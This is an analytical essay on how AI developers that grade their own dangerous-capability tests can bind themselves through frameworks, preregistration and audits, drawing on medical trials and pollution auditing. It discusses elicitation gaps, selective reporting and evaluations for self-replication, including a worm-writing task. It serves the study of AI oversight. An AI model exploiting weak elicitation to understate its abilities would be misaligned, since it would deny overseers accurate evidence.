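# Self-binding commitments by AI developers that design and grade their own safety tests

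## Why a developer that grades its own safety tests needs to bind itself

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a new model, and often during training, they test whether it could cause severe harm or help someone else to, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The company that builds the model usually chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides what score would be alarming and reports the result. It then decides whether to go ahead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established way to validate that decision before release.

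Having developers design and grade their own safety tests would be bad if they were dishonest, and it is still fairly bad if they are honest, because outsiders can't tell the difference. A developer that wants people to believe its results therefore has to bind itself first, which means limiting its own later choices so that others can rely on its promises. A promise is a credible commitment if the developer will still have reason to keep it, or be unable to break it, once keeping it becomes difficult. Since 2023, developers have published policies that tie test results to safeguards, and some have since taken on legal duties or let outside assessors in. Preregistration is an older form of self-binding, long used in medicine, in which the developer makes a dated record of the test, the analysis and the pass mark before seeing any results.

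### From a test score to a decision

Some evaluations are written exams, such as multiple-choice questions on biology. Others give the model a task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it must break into a prepared computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Companies also employ red teams, people who try to get dangerous help from a model.

Nearly all of this testing uses proxies, since no one will have a model make a real pathogen to find out whether it can. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind evaluations, sets the condition that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route to the same harm that the testers never thought of, failing the proxy is weak evidence of safety. Testers who understand human attackers well can sometimes defend the assumption that success at the proxy is necessary.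 It is unclear how anyone would defend it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might take a route that no human would.

Developers link test scores to action through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that name capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer adds monitoring and tighter security, or stops. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

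OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area of risk. A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs robust safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

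In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach the upper threshold, Critical. Roughly, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and told reporters that it would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded both that Astra met the threshold and that the company's new safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

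The framework had some effect, since a test result delayed a commercially important product. But OpenAI also read the results, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough. Meanwhile, it was preparing a new version of the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

### What the developer chooses

Between the model and the announcement lie six choices, and the developer makes all of them.

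A developer that runs its own safety tests picks the tests and decides how much each one counts. Suppose a model does well on a written biology exam but poorly on a long planning exercise. The developer may reasonably think the planning exercise is closer to the real danger and give it more weight, which makes the model look safer. If the scores were reversed, it might find good reasons to give the exam more weight instead.

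The developer also decides how much effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or repeated tries. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) collects examples of how much this can change scores. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

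Simple arithmetic explains that second jump. A model that solves a task on 10% of single tries will solve it at least once in ten independent tries 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a real attacker would get ten tries and could tell which had worked. This doesn't show that the models were dangerous, and Stein-Perlman grants that Meta's was not, but Meta was wrong to treat the low score as proof. Few developers explain why their testing effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because its policy listed techniques such as fine-tuning but never tied them to the effort that real attackers would make.

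Testing has to stop at some point, and the developer decides when. Engineers rightly look for a fault in the test when a score is alarming. They have less reason to look when a score is reassuring, even though it may be reassuring only because the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format. If the team looks only for errors that exaggerate the danger, its results will still contain errors that understate it.

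If a developer doesn't state a pass mark before testing, it can call the same score a pass or a fail after seeing it. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI concluded that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at them but, as Stein-Perlman complains, didn't say what score would have counted as sufficient.

A developer also chooses which results to publish. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what the model can do, and the later ones show whether it refuses. A developer that publishes only the later results may report a low score that would rise if an attacker got around the refusals.

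Finally, the developer can rewrite the rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company.

Even if nobody lies, a team with a launch date will tend to make each of these choices in the way that lets it launch, because there is usually more than one defensible answer.

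### What free choice does to the evidence

Suppose a model is above a threshold, and the developer can choose among five variants of a test. On each variant, the model has an independent 30% chance of looking reassuring anyway. If the developer fixes one variant in advance, the result is misleading 30% of the time. If it can try all five and publish the result it likes best, it lacks a reassuring result only when all five look alarming, which has a probability of 0.7^5, or about 17%. The other 83% of the time, it has a genuine reassuring result to publish.

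Suppose a model that is truly below the threshold looks reassuring on any one variant 90% of the time. If the test is fixed in advance, a reassuring result is three times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one (0.9 against 0.3). If the developer can choose which variant to report, the safe model produces a reassuring result practically always and the dangerous one 83% of the time. The ratio is then about 1.2, so someone reading the announcement learns almost nothing about whether the model is safe.

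The harm comes from choosing which result to count after seeing them all, not from running five tests. Had the developer promised to run all five and go by the majority, the dangerous model would have passed only 16% of the time, about half as often as with a single test. The 83% figure is something of a worst case, because real test variants share a model, a team and often the same elicitation, so they would tend to be wrong together. The true figure would lie between 30% and 83%.

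### Why a sincere promise can fail later

A developer can fix the test and the pass mark beforehand, but it still has to honour them when the result comes in. By then it has paid for the training run, and a rival may have just launched something better. Economists call this time inconsistency, when the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out, even though the developer sincerely intended to follow it.

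A rough condition tells when a promise survives. Let p be the chance that others detect a breach, L the loss the developer then suffers, and G what it gains by the breach. The promise holds if

p × L > G

Suppose a developer would gain 200 units by breaking a promise and lose 300 if caught. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected loss is 150, which is less than the gain, so the promise fails. At 0.9 the expected loss is 270, so the promise holds, even though the developer's character is the same. The break-even chance of detection is two-thirds.

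All three quantities are awkward for AI developers. Vague wording lowers p, because no one can catch a company missing a pass mark it never stated. On L, Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, points to SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI is valued at $730 billion. If the fine were the only loss, a company certain to be caught would still come out ahead by breaking any promise when doing so gained it more than $1 million. Customers may also leave and staff may resign, but those losses are hard to estimate in advance and easy to underestimate.

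G also grows with competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Crossing a threshold would have forced a slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. In February 2026, the company dropped its core promise to pause.

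The inequality leaves out conscience. Many people would keep a burdensome promise simply because they had made it. But outsiders can't easily tell who would, and the people who made the promise may no longer be in charge when it has to be kept.

### Five questions to ask of a commitment

1. Did the developer make it before the result? A pass mark chosen afterwards can always sit just above the score.
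2. Is it precise? Two people who disagree about the company should still agree on what would count as breaking the promise.
3. Would anyone see a breach? If only employees know how the developer ran a test, p depends on an employee speaking up.
4. Can someone else stop a change? A rule that the developer can amend alone binds it only until the next amendment.
5. What would a breach cost, compared with what the developer would gain?

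Precise commitments are hard to write. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are protections in case the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording of its commitment was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods.

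The wording of OpenAI's framework partly supports each side. Its list of safeguards for this level includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition attached, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions long-range autonomy. The plainer reading seems to go against OpenAI, and two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the language was unambiguous. No independent body existed to settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

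### Breach, open revision and quiet revision

A developer breaks a promise by acting against it while it is still in force. The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later with a MASK score of 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. When a developer announces an exemption only once a model has exceeded the limit, the exemption is hard to distinguish from a breach.

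In an open revision, the developer announces the rule change, with its date and preferably a reason. Anthropic's policy ends with a changelog that lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026, some of which weakened the policy. An open revision can remove everything that made a promise valuable, but outsiders at least know what they have lost and can argue about it.

Quiet revision is a change in practice that nobody announces. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described one biology benchmark as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman found that for Claude 4, Anthropic reported that its models were below the threshold on that benchmark without mentioning its earlier judgement. There may have been a good reason for the change, but a reader of the later report would not have known about it.

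If critics punish a developer as severely for announcing a change to a commitment as for breaking one, the developer has a strong incentive to make changes quietly.

### The case against rigid rules

A serious objection to self-binding is that a rule written in ignorance can require the wrong action. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not warrant those safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing. In the same revision it dropped prespecified tests because it thought they could miss emerging risks or be too conservative. It had also found that a three-month testing schedule led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over better ones.

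In a more recent case, the model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. A developer that had committed in 2025 to a fixed list of questions would have had to use the worse test.

A mistaken rule may let a dangerous model through or halt a harmless one. Anthropic argues that a unilateral halt could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, on balance favors honesty about such constraints over commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

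These are good reasons to allow revision, but weaker reasons to let the developer revise alone or after seeing the score. A company could leave the content of its rules open and commit to a procedure for changing them, under which it would publish its reasons, need someone else's consent, and apply any new rule only to the next model. This helps less than one would hope, because the result that exposes a bad threshold is often the same result that makes the threshold burdensome. A developer that concludes its limit was too strict in the same month its model crosses it may be right, but it may also be unable to tell, even privately, whether it changed its mind because the limit was too strict or because the model had crossed it.

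## Before 2023: preregistration, independent audit and early proposals for AI

Other fields have long dealt with people who test their own work and want it to pass, such as a researcher who has spent ten years on a heart drug or a factory owner who measures the factory's pollution. In medicine, the main remedy has been to make researchers write down in advance what they will count as success. For pollution, company accounts and food safety, governments and buyers rely on outside auditors. Both remedies can work well, but in their usual form they are much weaker than they look.

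### Naming the outcome in advance

A trial of a heart drug records many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and artery width. Researchers who could choose among them after the trial would have the same advantage as an AI developer that publishes only the best of several test results. They are therefore supposed to name a primary outcome in advance, which decides whether the trial succeeded. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where they enter that choice with a date.

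*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after registration became common. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on were registered, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit.

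Registration shouldn't be credited with all of that drop. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, such as a shift away from placebo comparisons, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes the extra benefit of a new treatment harder to detect, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Very large trials also often fail to show a benefit. Of the 120 reviewed in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design can't establish cause.

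The registered trials themselves provide the more persuasive evidence. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the 25 teams could have announced a success, close to the old rate of 57%. In 7 of the 30 earlier papers, researchers never specified a primary outcome, so they had this freedom.

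Researchers can register a trial after it has begun. By the dates in Kaplan and Irvin's list, 12 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist, so those teams must have registered partway through. Registering then could still bind them, provided they had not yet seen which patients were doing better.

Psychologists have gone further with the registered report. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before collecting any data, and if the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the results whether or not they support the hypothesis. *Preregistration in practice*, a comparison of psychology studies, reports that Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 44% of published registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. The 96% figure is probably higher than the share of psychologists' hypotheses that are correct.

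Some of that gap has causes other than researchers binding themselves. Ordinary journals prefer positive results, and negative ones often go unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published but only 48% of negative ones. Researchers may also choose the registered format for hypotheses they already doubt. The gap is smaller in two comparisons reported in *Preregistration in practice* that also counted studies with only a recorded plan. Positive results were 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other.

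*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports, which follow a fixed plan, with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

The idea became popular only recently, but Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace it to the mid-1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. Parapsychologists have good reason to bind themselves, because few outsiders will take their word for a positive result.

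### Switched outcomes

Registering a plan does little unless someone compares it with the published report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a standard that requires researchers to report every outcome they planned and declare any change. For each trial, the team found the plan recorded before the trial began, read the paper and its appendices, and listed every mismatch. This took one to seven hours per trial.

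Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the standard. The researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted a switch as correct if the researchers had declared it, so a sentence of explanation would have been enough to avoid most of these failures. (Their own team added two outcomes at the end of the project, and declared both.)

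Many of the switches may have been harmless, and the team did not judge motives. But an earlier review they cite found eight studies that had checked the effect of switching. Switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one. *The Lancet* published most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal* explained that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

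A registry makes it possible to detect a broken promise, but someone still has to spend hours reading, and researchers who break one lose almost nothing if journals won't publish what the reader finds. The heart trials may also look so much better partly because the institute that funded them was directly involved in most of the later ones, so it was well placed to notice if a team changed its primary outcome.

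### Who pays the auditor

The obvious remedy is to make someone responsible for checking, but the firm under inspection usually chooses and pays the inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

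The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it could no longer choose a lenient one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed. Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out back-checks, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat the auditor's measurements at the same spots. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check. In the second year their pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

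The researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their boiler emissions, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with only 19% of the back-checks, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

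The new arrangements cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters.

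The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains that pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by a factor of less than one and a half. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly at plants where they were likely to prompt action by the regulator.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, which seems right. Auditors could have taken higher pay without reporting more accurately, and back-checks alone would not have stopped a reputation for leniency from winning them business. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution just as the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus's effect. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per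 plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

The old Gujarat system at least involved an outsider, whereas for India's national environmental impact assessments, the company proposing a project wrote the assessment itself. A former environment minister described the flaw: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report." Duflo and colleagues judge that the system failed because of this. Self-certification of this kind also hides how often it fails, because there is no second set of measurements to compare with the company's own. The researchers in Gujarat could say how many reports were false only because they had paid for a second set.

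### Early proposals for AI

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe how competition might keep an AI company from being as careful as it wants to be. If whoever finishes first gains most, and one company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to do the same. The companies may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. The argument assumes that being first is valuable, and the researchers concede that it sometimes isn't.

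They model each company's decision as a bet on what its rival will do. Let q be the chance, in the company's opinion, that the rival takes care. The outcome is worth a to the company if both take care, b if it takes care alone, c if it cuts corners while the rival takes care, and d if both cut corners. Taking care is the better bet if

q × a + (1 − q) × b > q × c + (1 − q) × d

Suppose a is 10, b is 0, c is 12 and d is 4. Both companies would prefer 10 each to 4 each, but each does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so trust between them doesn't help. Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 on any company that cuts corners, so that c falls to 9 and d to 1. Taking care then has the higher expected payoff whenever a company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to take care too.

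Askell and colleagues propose joint safety research, more openness to oversight, and rewards or penalties tied to safety standards. They mention only briefly that a company might deliberately create an incentive for itself as a commitment mechanism. Their examples from other industries support outside enforcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the US nuclear industry inspects its own plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

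In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This was an early and admirable attempt by an AI developer to bind itself. But the promise depends on whether the rival is safety-conscious enough, and a company racing to build the same technology is badly placed to judge that.

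In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted that dozens of AI organizations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to check them. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. They pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around it, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. They added that recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards could fail.

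The group made ten recommendations, ranging from secure hardware to funding for academic computing. Four of them dealt with institutions: third-party auditing, red teams, bounties for outsiders who find safety problems or bias, and the sharing of information about accidents. The group was cautious about auditing, proposing a task force to study how to conduct and fund it and leaving open who should pay.

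Large developers now do red-teaming routinely, and California's SB 53 has introduced modest penalties. Auditing has developed more slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the 2020 report, found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave deeper access usually did so under private contracts, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper called for rules to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors and for other ways of paying auditors, the same problems that the Gujarat experiment addressed. Several developers changed their arrangements with outside evaluators later in 2026.

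### How far the comparison with AI holds

A clinical trial measures a stable outcome. One trial in Kaplan and Irvin's list, a study of aspirin in women, began in 1991 and reported in 2005, and a heart attack meant the same thing at the end as at the start. AI tests become outdated much faster, because models learn to solve them or the answers appear in their training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. The models also change. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that each finding include its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold.

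This is a good argument against fixing a list of questions years ahead, but a weaker one against preregistration, because a plan has to last only from the day the developer records it until the result comes in. That could have been years for the aspirin trial, but it may be a few weeks for a test of an AI model, and a developer could write a new plan for each model. Plans for medical trials don't have to be rigid either, since researchers can change an outcome under CONSORT as long as they declare the change and give reasons.

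Back-checks should in some ways be easier for AI than for factories. A factory can turn on its filters just for the day of the visit, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. But in Gujarat everyone accepted the same measurements and the state set the limits. An AI developer usually picks both the test and the threshold, so a back-check could confirm that it reported its score accurately without showing whether a model with that score was safe.

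Drug sponsors and AI developers also tend to want different results from their tests. The sponsor of an ordinary drug trial hopes to find an effect, and it has some reason to be thorough because careless work, such as letting patients skip doses, tends to hide effects. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, and careless work makes that result more likely.

The closer medical parallel is the non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Patients who skip doses can make the two treatments look alike, so a carelessly run trial may help the sponsor. Of the 17 such trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, at least 15 met their goal. Many of the treatments were probably just as good, so this doesn't mean that anyone ran the trials badly. But it does suggest that an AI developer's plan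 should specify the elicitation effort, such as how many tries the model gets, as well as the test and the pass mark. Otherwise the developer could follow its plan exactly and still get a low score by not trying very hard.

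## 2023 and 2024: the first scaling policies and the end of fixed tests

AI developers began making public promises about dangerous capabilities in the summer of 2023. The earliest were worded so loosely that it was hard to say what would break them. In September, Anthropic published a policy that came close to preregistration. It set out a list of tasks, a pass mark, a minimum effort and a testing schedule. Anthropic removed most of these details in October 2024.

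### Promises to the White House, and a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment and assigned nobody to check compliance.

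Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the checking themselves. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, Anthropic scored 80% and Apple came last with 13%. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. With eleven zeros and no full marks on three questions, it can't exceed 21%.)

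The scores measure what companies published, but the companies had not promised to publish most of the information being scored. A company with excellent security scores zero if it doesn't disclose its practices, and there are good reasons not to. Some scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behavior.

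The researchers, too, struggled with vague wording, such as the companies' commitment "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and disagreed about a quarter of the time, partly because they couldn't tell what the commitments required.

A promise with a number in it can be just as ambiguous. Also in July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the next four years. On the narrowest reading, the team would get 5% of that July 2023 amount in each of the four years, which is far less than a fifth of everything OpenAI runs, because the company's total was growing fast.

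The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it never came close to getting the pledged 20%. The four years had not run out, so OpenAI could say it had not missed any deadline. But the pledge had no yearly schedule, so outsiders learned that OpenAI was falling behind only because people who knew left or talked to reporters.

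### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September. The policy adapted its levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where worse germs require stricter precautions. Each numbered AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards for models of a certain degree of danger. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much to what an attacker could find with a search engine. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that made theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely. It also promised to release the model only if experts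 had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet these standards. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, called this perhaps the most notable part of the RSP. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which was sensible because a company is unlikely to pause if it can't afford to.

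A promise to stop means little if the company can decide afterwards that its model was never dangerous, so a lot depends on the test. To test for self-copying, Anthropic listed five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads from one badly protected computer to the next. Another was to add a feature to a well-known open-source program. The model would get ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 a try, and would pass the task if it succeeded once. If it passed at least half the tasks, it had reached the warning line.

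Allowing ten tries at each task makes a model much more likely to pass at least three of the five. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent tries at each task, its chance of passing at least three is 77% with ten tries per task and below 1% with one.

Anthropic also set a cost threshold for elicitation, the extra work that brings out a model's capabilities. It would count a model as dangerous if fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the threshold would be $1 million.

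Anthropic also promised to test every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had never improved.) It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, which left a sixfold buffer. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the warning line is at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at 99 and finds nothing, then tests again at 396, which is still below 600. If the buffer were really threefold, the danger would begin at 300, and Anthropic could train a dangerous model before its next test. The scheme therefore worked only if the buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, and nobody had a good way to measure the buffer.

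If a model reached the warning line before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would have to construct new tests and update the policy before resuming training. Changing the policy required approval from the board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The people running the training therefore could not move the line by themselves, though the board was still part of the company. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that there would always be another line ahead, but it withdrew that promise in March 2025.

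Parts of the policy were unfinished. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them. Biological weapons were the misuse it planned to work on first, but it had not specified a test for them and intended to develop one with experts. It also kept the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

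In a footnote, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring how much danger its own model added. Without that rule, a company can nearly always excuse its model by arguing that it adds little danger when rivals already offer similar ones.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out that December. OpenAI would rate each model, before and after adding safeguards, as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would not release a model that was still above Medium with safeguards, and if the model was still above High, OpenAI would develop it further only to make it safer.

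These are clear lines, but OpenAI gave itself wide discretion in deciding whether a model had crossed them. Its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of test results and pass marks. It could also release a model with High abilities if it judged that its own safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium. OpenAI did promise that independent auditors would check the scorecard results, at intervals set by its internal Safety Advisory Group or when its leadership or board asked.

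The chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, including those to change the framework, and the board could reverse them, which on paper gave it real power over a launch. A month earlier, however, the board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he had returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had fired him then left the board, and their successors had good reason to be cautious about overruling him because of a test score.

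Google DeepMind (2024) published its first Frontier Safety Framework the following May. It named seven capability thresholds, one of which a model would cross if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological weapon. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the framework as exploratory and said they hoped to have it fully in force by early 2025.

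Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an early critique, its tests were supposed to have a buffer of at least sixfold, which would only just cover that interval. If a model triggered an early warning before safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold or "implement additional protocols". Its example of such a protocol was a more precise early-warning test, so it could have responded to a warning by building a different test and still have kept its commitment. Anthropic also allowed replacement tests, but only after a pause and with the board's approval.

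| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase, and after major breakthroughs in method | "Aiming" for every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| What triggers a halt | A model reaches a warning line before the next level's safeguards are ready | Risk after safeguards is above Medium (no release) or above High (no further development) | A model sets off an early warning before safeguards are ready, unless "additional protocols" are enough |
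| Who decides | No single person named; the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Nobody named |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Nobody named |

### The Seoul commitments

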